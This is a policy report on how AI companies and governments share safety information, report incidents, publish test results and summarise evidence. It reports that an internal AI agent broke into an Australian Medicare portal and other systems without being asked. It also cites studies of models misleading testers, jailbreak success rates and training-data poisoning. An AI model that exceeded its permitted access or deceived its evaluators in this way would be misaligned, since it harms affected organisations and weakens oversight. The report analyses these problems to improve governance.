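| A jailbreak, software flaw or attacker's method | Low | It helps each company repair its own product and reveals little about its business |
| Test methods, and results for released models | Low | Customers gain from better testing |
| Results for unreleased models | Moderate | They may reveal what a rival will release and when |
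| A joint safety standard | Moderate | Large companies could set requirements that smaller ones cannot afford |
| Computing budgets, costs or training plans | High | Rivals could use them to coordinate how much they produce |
| An agreement to delay releases or pause training | High | It directly restricts output |
| Prices or customers | Very high | This is the classic form of cartel |

The Frontier Model Forum covers the low-risk exchanges. A cautious lawyer may still advise against them, and Felstead argues that the mere possibility of legal action can deter lawful cooperation. US regulators made such cooperation harder in 2024 when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

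On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

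The subscribers object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation either. They will probably need more than the executives' public statements to prove an agreement, because supporting the same idea in public is not in itself an agreement. The case concerns the pace of development and has little bearing on whether companies may warn each other of a flaw. It could still make companies more careful about discussing either, now that executives have seen their own words used as evidence.

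Amodei's essay had already asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes both Amodei and Altman.

Washington was divided over whether to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption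 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Critics outside government think the companies can discuss safety without an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. The competition lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows companies to coordinate more than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors in November whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. Anthropic had asked for such guidance in a 2024 submission that Felstead quotes.

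Guidance shows how regulators intend to act, but it does not stop private citizens from suing, and private citizens brought the September case. Congress can offer stronger protection without granting a full exemption. Under an existing law on joint research, companies that notify the government of a project face only ordinary damages if they lose, instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead recommends building on laws like this one.

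Altman's view is convincing for most of the exchanges in this section. Companies can share jailbreaks, incident reports and test methods now, preferably through an intermediary that removes commercial details. Amodei's request makes more sense for a joint pause, which is hard to defend under existing law. A broad exemption covering both would protect the riskiest agreements in order to permit exchanges that are probably already legal.

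### Reporting incidents to government

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which is voluntary, continuous and runs in several directions. An incident report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after a defined event. These reports are one of the few ways officials can learn how models behave in use.

California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

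| | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | EU code, published in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Companies that signed the code |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | 15 days | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
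| Emergencies | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | None required | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Who else learns | The public, through yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 | No duty to tell other developers |

The European deadlines are shorter for most serious events, but the definitions of an incident matter as much as the deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury from a stolen or altered model, death or injury from a loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into a computer system without hurting anyone might not qualify.

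The Frontier Model Forum warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because companies need time to find the cause of an incident. It also worries that broad definitions would leave officials with too many minor cases to handle. These are fair objections to demanding a full analysis within days. Under the European code, companies submit a short initial report and explain the incident later, which largely avoids the first problem. The forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in generous deadlines.

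The forum argues that companies would tell their rivals less about near misses if doing so automatically created a duty to report them to a regulator. A sensible rule would make the duty depend only on the event, whether or not the company has told its rivals.

Fines alone are unlikely to change much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the maximum fine under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. An embarrassing disclosure could easily cost a company worth many billions of dollars more than that, and the company may expect to keep the incident secret. In the game, the penalty is therefore probably below 2.

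### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody had asked it to do this. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

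Documents released by the Australian parliament show that news of the breach travelled slowly. The last date in the table comes from ABC News, and the others come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese originally dated the breach to 18 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
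| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

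The longest delay was the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach. The company found it only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Better monitoring could have shortened this delay, but a reporting deadline could not, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to report. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff immediately.

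OpenAI then waited another 29 days because, it said, it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, which is good evidence for short initial reports. A five-day limit like the EU's for serious cybersecurity breaches would have produced one by 17 August, 24 days before the email.

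Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would clearly have helped Australia, however. Nobody died or was injured, and the model was internal and operated outside Europe. Even if either rule had applied, OpenAI would have reported to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. A victim in another country needs to hear directly from the company or through an agreement between governments.

The last delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the message about 35 hours later and spent several days checking it. Albanese called notifying the government this way unacceptable, with good reason, since a company whose agent has entered a government system should telephone a senior official. But the government also took a long time, nine days, to pass the warning along internally.

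Besides this breach, OpenAI's agents had affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. Anthropic had revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations that it did not name. Other developers running similar agents needed to know how these escapes happened. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement could have covered the escapes as a concern about models acting on their own, but there is no public record of whether either company used it.

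### Flaws that outsiders find

OpenAI had reported its own incident through a channel meant for flaws. Software companies have long received flaw reports from outsiders. The finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publishes the finding. This gives the company a reason to act and lets others learn from the mistake.

The practice fits AI models less well. A software flaw usually affects one product, while a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the finder would have to contact each company. Companies may also disagree about whether something is a flaw, especially if the complaint is about dangerous advice or flattery rather than a security breach. Also, 90 days is most of the time it takes for models' time horizons to double. A 30-day deadline would suit many jailbreaks better, with extensions if the company has to retrain the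 model.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a centre to pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. The form would record the model version and the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. The centre would need strict security because it would hold details of unfixed flaws from the whole industry. It could also forward reports to government testers, who could check whether the fixes worked.

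### Agreeing on the response in advance

Faster reports are of limited use if nobody has decided what to do with them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together when prevention fails. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will sometimes fail, and without a plan, the people who have to respond would first discuss it seriously during the crisis.

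Mengesha's explanation resembles the sharing game. Everyone benefits from a good response, but the burden falls on the companies that slow down or keep staff in reserve, so each company prepares too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

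Other fields have partial solutions. International health rules require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms in an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies regularly bring together operators of critical infrastructure. Sharing is harder in AI because accidents do not fall into neat categories and there may not be decades to learn from small failures.

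Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond.

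Without the bond, a company could file an impressive plan and ignore it. Companies would also resist the bond more than any other part of the proposal. Mengesha acknowledges that they value vague commitments, which leave them free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Without legislation, the registry would probably begin as a voluntary exercise, and the companies with the weakest plans could stay out. The registry has one legal advantage over direct talks, because each company would file its plan with the government instead of agreeing it with rivals. The authority would still need legal advice before encouraging several companies to pause at the same point.

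A first drill could simulate an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's computers. Such a drill would have required OpenAI to name who would call the Australian government and how soon, and Services Australia to name who would answer. It could have tested both arrangements in an afternoon.

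## Deciding which test results to publish

Incident reports go to a few people who can act on them. A government tester's findings could help many more people, including researchers, rival developers and businesses choosing a model, but some findings could also help criminals. The tester therefore has to decide who may see each result.

### Four ways to handle a result

A tester can publish everything, publish a summary and share the details only with approved readers, or tell only the people who can fix the problem. The tester can also classify the result, which legally restricts it to people with a security clearance.

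| Choice | Who can learn from it | Who could misuse it | How an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone, including attackers who could not have run the test themselves | Outsiders repeat the test or reanalyse the data |
| Public summary with a restricted annex | Everyone learns the result, and approved readers learn the details | Attackers learn what is possible, but not how to do it | Approved readers check the details, and outsiders can notice an implausible summary |
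| Disclosure only to those who can fix the problem | The developer, and other companies with the same flaw | A recipient, or a thief who steals the report | The developer cannot reproduce the problem |
| Classification | Officials with clearance and a reason to see it | Spies, dishonest insiders, or an agency that wants to exploit the flaw | Another cleared official checks the work |

Errors are a real danger in this field, and they are harder to catch when fewer people see a result. When national institutes first tested a model together, small differences in method could change the results. A mistake in a public report may embarrass the tester, but if the report is classified, officials could hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one without anyone noticing the error. When a tester discloses results privately, the main check on its work is the developer, which has a commercial reason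 to dispute unfavorable findings.

A tester can publish some parts of an evaluation and withhold others. For Mythos Preview, UK AISI published the success rates, the number of attempts and the weaknesses of the tests. Businesses could use this information to judge how urgently to improve their defences, but knowing that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would not help anyone break into a network.

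### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including those of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the agency to stop publishing them. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s account, these officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, wanted a pause while the government implemented the order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

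This reason for a pause was much weaker by August, when the order's 60-day deadline passed and the administration finalised its framework for testing models before release. But CAISI was still not publishing on 8 November, five months after the *Journal*'s report. If the time horizons of leading models double every 110 days, they grow about 2.6-fold in five months.

The framework stayed secret too. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration planned to show it only to participating companies, which left researchers and allied governments to guess what it contained. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark of hacking abilities, but not for the framework. One White House official seemed to accept this, telling Axios that the administration would not necessarily share unclassified material with the public.

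On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four government offices for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order created. The group filed its request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold some kinds of information. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", and no office had produced a record three weeks after the request.

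The group sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on its behalf that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The first records arrived within two weeks, and the group sent them to Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic. Almost everything in the 132 pages was blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

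The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the government held back:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
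- a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model

The government has a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names. Thieves could target an organisation if they knew it had early access to a dangerous model, and the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, but the exemption it used covers only properly classified information. The official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, but it is still hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or who makes the decision. Bot Mutiny found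 no court ruling on the government's reasons.

Freedom-of-information law is too slow to be the main check on secret test results. Even with a lawyer, a narrow request and a court case, Protect Democracy waited 84 days for a refusal. AI models' time horizons grow by about 70% over that period. Other requesters may wait longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. The law is more useful for obtaining rules and legal opinions, which stay relevant for longer than scores.

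### Who CAISI's staff answer to

Control over CAISI had been moving towards the White House for months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the agency. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he helped stop its publications. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

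In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office. In the story, published by ABC News, critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the agency more prominence and money. The agency receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had lost two directors since April, the first within days of being hired.

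There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But with CAISI publishing nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. An informal arrangement makes this worse because it leaves no clear record of who approved a report or asked for changes. A formal move to the White House with a written publication policy would be easier to check.

### Security and openness

Officials had good reason to halt publication until they agreed on rules. The best argument for the halt is that they could still publish results after waiting a month, but could not take back what they had already revealed. Attackers can also use scores to identify which model is best at a particular kind of attack, and therefore which one is worth stealing or jailbreaking. Even if each report looks harmless, a series of them could reveal what the government tests for and what it overlooks. Officials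 had just learned that a model could take over a simulated corporate network, and the *Journal* linked the halt to fears that such models could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.

This argument justifies a short pause and long-term protection of some details, but not withholding everything for five months. Developers publish their own scores in system cards, and UK AISI had already published its tests of Mythos, so attackers could learn much of the same information elsewhere. Secrecy achieves least for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because attackers can download them and run their own tests.

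Budd (2026) asked for CAISI to resume publishing its research "to the extent possible", while accepting that adversaries might steal American technology or manipulate AI systems. The senator argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped developers and businesses avoid them. The letter also called for CAISI to work with the NSA. That would be a sensible division of labour, since the NSA knows more about attackers and CAISI has more experience of working with outside researchers.

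CAISI's reports were useful partly because researchers could check their own work against them. A university group can run a test on an identical copy of an open-weight model and compare its score with the government's. If the scores differ, one of the tests may be flawed. For closed models, a government report may be the only independent evidence gathered before release. Nobody has measured how much research the halt has delayed or weakened. Protect Democracy claimed in its court papers that secrecy about the framework harms independent evaluators, investors and California legislators working on AI standards, but it was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly.

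UK AISI partly filled the gap with its reports until September, when it temporarily lost early access to new American models. Outsiders therefore had no published results from American or British government testing of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In December 2026, AI companies and the US government had to decide how much to reveal about flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message. These flaws are particularly hard to fix because every system that relies on the affected method has to change.

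On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The warnings confused people. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

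Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, but did not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates.

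Nobody had told the public which methods were affected, or whether they were broken or only weaker than expected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" filled by increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. A separate Anthropic paper added to the confusion by describing theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, the kind of cryptography that the NSA was urging people to adopt. Three days after the government's warning, the joint statement explained that the two discoveries were unrelated. The agencies could have said so on the first day without helping an attacker.

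A simple comparison shows when it makes sense to withhold the details of a flaw. Let P be the number of months it takes to fix the flaw if the finder publishes everything, W the number if the finder withholds the details, and R the number before attackers discover the flaw themselves. Publication leaves people exposed for P months. Withholding leaves them exposed for W − R months, or not at all if the fix comes first. Withholding therefore gives the shorter exposure when:

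W − P < R

A vague warning is better than full publication if it delays the fix by less time than attackers would need to find the flaw themselves. Suppose they would need six months. If full publication led to a fix in 24 months and a vague warning led to one in 27, the delay would be only three months, so the warning would be better. If the warning led to a fix in 36 months, the delay would be 12 months, so full publication would be better. This comparison favours publication too much, because publication gives the method to every attacker at once, while only a few may discover it independently.

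R could be short, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months and, as they pointed out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Knowing the details may also speed up the fix considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know them, moved the deadline for switching their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Organisations that have seen only the warning may not hurry as much. This is a good reason to privately brief the people who maintain browsers, banking systems and other widely used software, and to tell the public how serious the weaknesses are. Publishing a working method would still be reckless while most systems remain exposed.

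In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) thinks that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it can benefit from a flaw that others have not fixed. In this case it urged people to abandon vulnerable methods, which is evidence that it put defence first, but an agency with both jobs should still not decide alone what the public may know.

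Soghoian's post, updated on 7 December, also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the companies stop AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. Stopping research leaves fewer findings that could leak, but defenders will also find fewer flaws before attackers do.

### A release procedure

A tester can avoid much of this confusion by agreeing on a release procedure before it has any results. The head of the testing agency should make the decision, and security agencies should have 14 days to object in writing to specific passages. The wait makes the results only slightly out of date, since horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days, and the developer can use the time to fix problems. The review takes up security officials' time, and they may miss something.

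The tester should decide separately whether to publish each part of an evaluation, based on what that part contains, because one dangerous passage doesn't justify withholding a whole project. The defaults and dates below are suggestions.

| Part of the evaluation | Default | When to review or release it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates, method and known weaknesses | Publish | When the model is released |
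| Overall scores | Publish, unless they reveal a specific danger | When the model is released, or 4 months later if withheld |
| Test questions | Share with other trusted testers | When the tester retires the test |
| Steps of a working attack | Tell only those who can fix the flaw | After the fix, with a first review at 30 days |
| Names of partners with early access | Restrict | When the model becomes public |
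| Intelligence about particular attackers | Classify | After 1 year |

Deciding what to publish mainly takes reviewers' time. Up to May 2026, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month. If two people spent two days reviewing each one, they would need around 90 working days a year in total, less than half a full-time job. One reviewer should know what the agency has already published, because an attacker may be able to combine details from several reports.

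Withheld material should become public on a fixed date unless an official gives a written reason to extend the restriction. Four months is a reasonable limit for scores, since it is slightly longer than time horizons take to double and close to the time open-weight models need to catch up in hacking. A cryptographic flaw may need years of protection, but someone should still check regularly whether outsiders have found it. Reviews add work, and the backlog grows if officials extend every restriction. An overworked agency could also miss a deadline and release something dangerous, so it should get a warning a few weeks in advance.

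**Testers should publish their methods and uncertainty even when results are secret.** A tester that withholds a score can still publish the number of tasks and attempts, the time or tokens allowed, whether safeguards were on, and what the test could not measure. It should also disclose how much it has withheld and why, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its report. The drawbacks are that this takes a few days to write and may help developers tailor their models to the test.

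If a tester publishes reassuring scores and withholds alarming ones, readers will soon learn that a missing score is bad news. The tester can prevent this by applying the same rule to every model, such as delaying all scores on biological weapons by four months, though this also delays harmless results.

A tester can guard against later tampering by publishing a digital fingerprint of each part of a report on the day it is finished. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. When the report becomes public, anyone can check that it matches its fingerprints. The tester should add random characters to each part before calculating its code, or someone could find a short secret, such as a score out of ten, by trying every possibility. This method costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether the original report was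 right.

**A second group should check restricted findings.** The group needs the expertise and clearance to repeat the most important part of the test. It could come from a federally funded research centre, an allied institute or, for cryptography, a panel of university researchers. This is the most demanding step. Each check would take at least one to two weeks if it were as much work as a METR evaluation, the group would need access to the model, and security clearances can take months. Each extra organisation also increases the risk of a leak. The tester can limit the work and the risk by asking for a check only when a secret finding would delay a release, change a rule or stay secret beyond its first review. If that applied to a quarter of CAISI's evaluations, the group would do about six checks a year.

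The second group should be free to state publicly whether it agrees with a finding, and the tester should not be able to edit that statement. In the first week of December, independent cryptographers could have confirmed in one sentence how serious the weaknesses were, without naming any algorithm. The public would have learned more from that than from the assurance that there was no immediate threat.

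## Summarising the evidence for policymakers

Officials may not read published test results. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites 1,451 sources in 220 pages, according to a commentary by Fattahi (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ministers and their staff do not have time to read that many sources, so a scientific summary brings the research together, judges how far to trust it and shows where researchers disagree. Its writers have to decide how much checking is enough, because the evidence gets older while they check it.

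### How the *International AI Safety Report* is made

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the International AI Safety Report, and the British government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. DSIT, the British technology department, published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

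The second edition took a year to produce, and planning took almost half of that time, from February to July 2025. After consulting widely, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that come from the most capable models, and dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

A team of more than 30 then wrote the chapters, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers combined the chapters and sent them to the advisory panel and to senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. Bengio and colleagues thank about 70 individual reviewers, 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate.

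The most thoroughly checked evidence was probably several months old at publication, even though the cut-off for evidence was in December, only two months before. Reviewers worked from earlier drafts, so a result that arrived in late November either went in with little review or stayed out. Readers could allow for this if the writers put the measurement date beside each important number.

Governments have less control over the report's text than the advisory panel's membership might suggest. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say in their announcement, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member. The members give technical feedback but cannot veto anything. The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The US absence makes the report easier for American officials to ignore,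 though it does not make the science worse.

UK AISI hosts the secretariat and runs it with Mila, a research institute in Montreal where Bengio is scientific adviser. This gives the writers experienced support, but it also means UK AISI helps to run a report whose writers have to judge UK AISI's own tests. The writers have full discretion over the text, which gives some protection. It would also be sensible for someone with no connection to UK AISI to review the passages on its tests.

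Under its rules, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This helps keep countries with very different AI policies involved, but an official who reads that a safeguard often fails still has to work out what to do. The writers can help without recommending policies by comparing how well different measures work, and about a third of the report covers risk management. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, gives his opinions elsewhere. In a launch interview, published as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that it was now up to policymakers to act.

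### The Key Updates of 2025

Nine months after the first edition, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The team had decided to publish shorter reports, called Key Updates, between full editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised that the updates would be timely and still meet the full report's standards.

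The October update, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), revised the account of what models could do and why they were improving. Many of the biggest recent gains had come from training models to reason step by step rather than from building larger ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very difficult questions, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. The update also described a few laboratory studies in which models recognised a test and misled the people running it. It found little change in overall employment and wages.

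The November update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards. Attackers who tried ten times could still get past models' defences against malicious instructions about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could create a hidden weakness. At least 12 companies had published plans for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

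Both updates had smaller teams and apparently a lighter review. The October update lists 18 writers and five outside commenters, and the November update lists 13 writers and three outside commenters. The advisory panel gave technical feedback on both. The acknowledgements may understate the review, because the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names four civil society and industry organisations as contributors.

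The updates shortened the wait for new evidence, but that evidence may have been no more recent when it was published. The August score on Humanity's Last Exam was about two months old when the October update came out, and the full report also came out about two months after its cut-off. New accounts of models' capabilities came at uneven intervals, with one after nine months and another, in the full report, within the next four.

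These two accounts also show how a change of measure can confuse readers. In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best models succeeded half the time on some coding tasks that would take a person more than two hours. In February, they wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour. Both can be true, because reliable success is a stricter test than succeeding half the time, but a hurried reader could conclude that AI had become less capable between October and February.

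No Key Update seems to have appeared since February 2026. The Australian department counted only two when it revised its page on 1 June, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites the February edition as consulted on 21 October. This evidence is suggestive but not proof. If there was no later update, anyone who consulted the report in early December 2026 was using evidence at least a year old, and the time horizons of leading models had grown about tenfold since the cut-off.

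### Speed and review

A summary is easiest to produce when one organisation writes it from its own data. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing more than 30 models and included results that nobody else had. For example, the institute's testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The drawback is that the same organisation chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. The report also depends on access to new models, which UK AISI temporarily lost in September 2026.

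The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does much more checking. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 review comments. Experts reviewed the first draft, and experts and governments reviewed the second. The IPCC has completed six of these reports since 1990, five to eight years apart. The authors first met for the 2021 report in June 2018, the cut-off for new research was 31 January 2021, and the report came out on 9 August. A six-month gap makes little difference to the evidence on a century of warming, but the time horizons of AI models would grow about threefold in that period.

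Climate scientists now publish updates in the long gaps between IPCC reports. Since 2023, a separate group led by Piers Forster has released yearly figures for the most important indicators, such as human-caused warming. The group uses methods close to the IPCC's, which is much faster than reopening the argument about how to calculate each figure.

Medical researchers have gone further with "living" reviews. They keep searching for new studies, often every month, and revise the review when a study meets a test they set in advance, typically whether it would change the conclusion or how confident readers should be in it. The World Health Organization used a similar approach for its guideline on Covid-19 drugs. It published the first version in September 2020 and the ninth in March 2022, with an average of about ten weeks between versions.

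Updating reviews on a fixed timetable suits some subjects badly. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) examined 100 medical reviews and found that half went at least five and a half years without needing an update, but 7% already needed one on the day they were published. A living review, which is updated as new evidence appears, avoids both unnecessary revisions and long waits, but it requires funding for a team to keep searching even when nothing changes.

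AI evidence also accumulates differently from medical evidence. Ten trials of the same drug give a more precise answer than one, but a test of a new AI model largely replaces the result for the previous model. People maintaining a living review of AI would therefore spend less effort combining results and more deciding which conclusions the newest result has overturned.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly for such a large body. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than four months later. Some of its data dated from 28 May, five weeks before publication. But a report can use recent data and still contain out-of-date conclusions. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) put the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven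 months, although METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was under three months.

The panel also responded quickly to a single event. On 21 September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, releasing it before editing was complete so that world leaders meeting in New York could use it. The Medicare breach became public three days later, and a brief designed for revision could have added it within days.

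| Summary | Who controls the wording | Interval so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent writers | 12 months | Scores go out of date between editions |
| Key Updates | A smaller group of the same writers | Two in late 2025, apparently none since | No fixed schedule |
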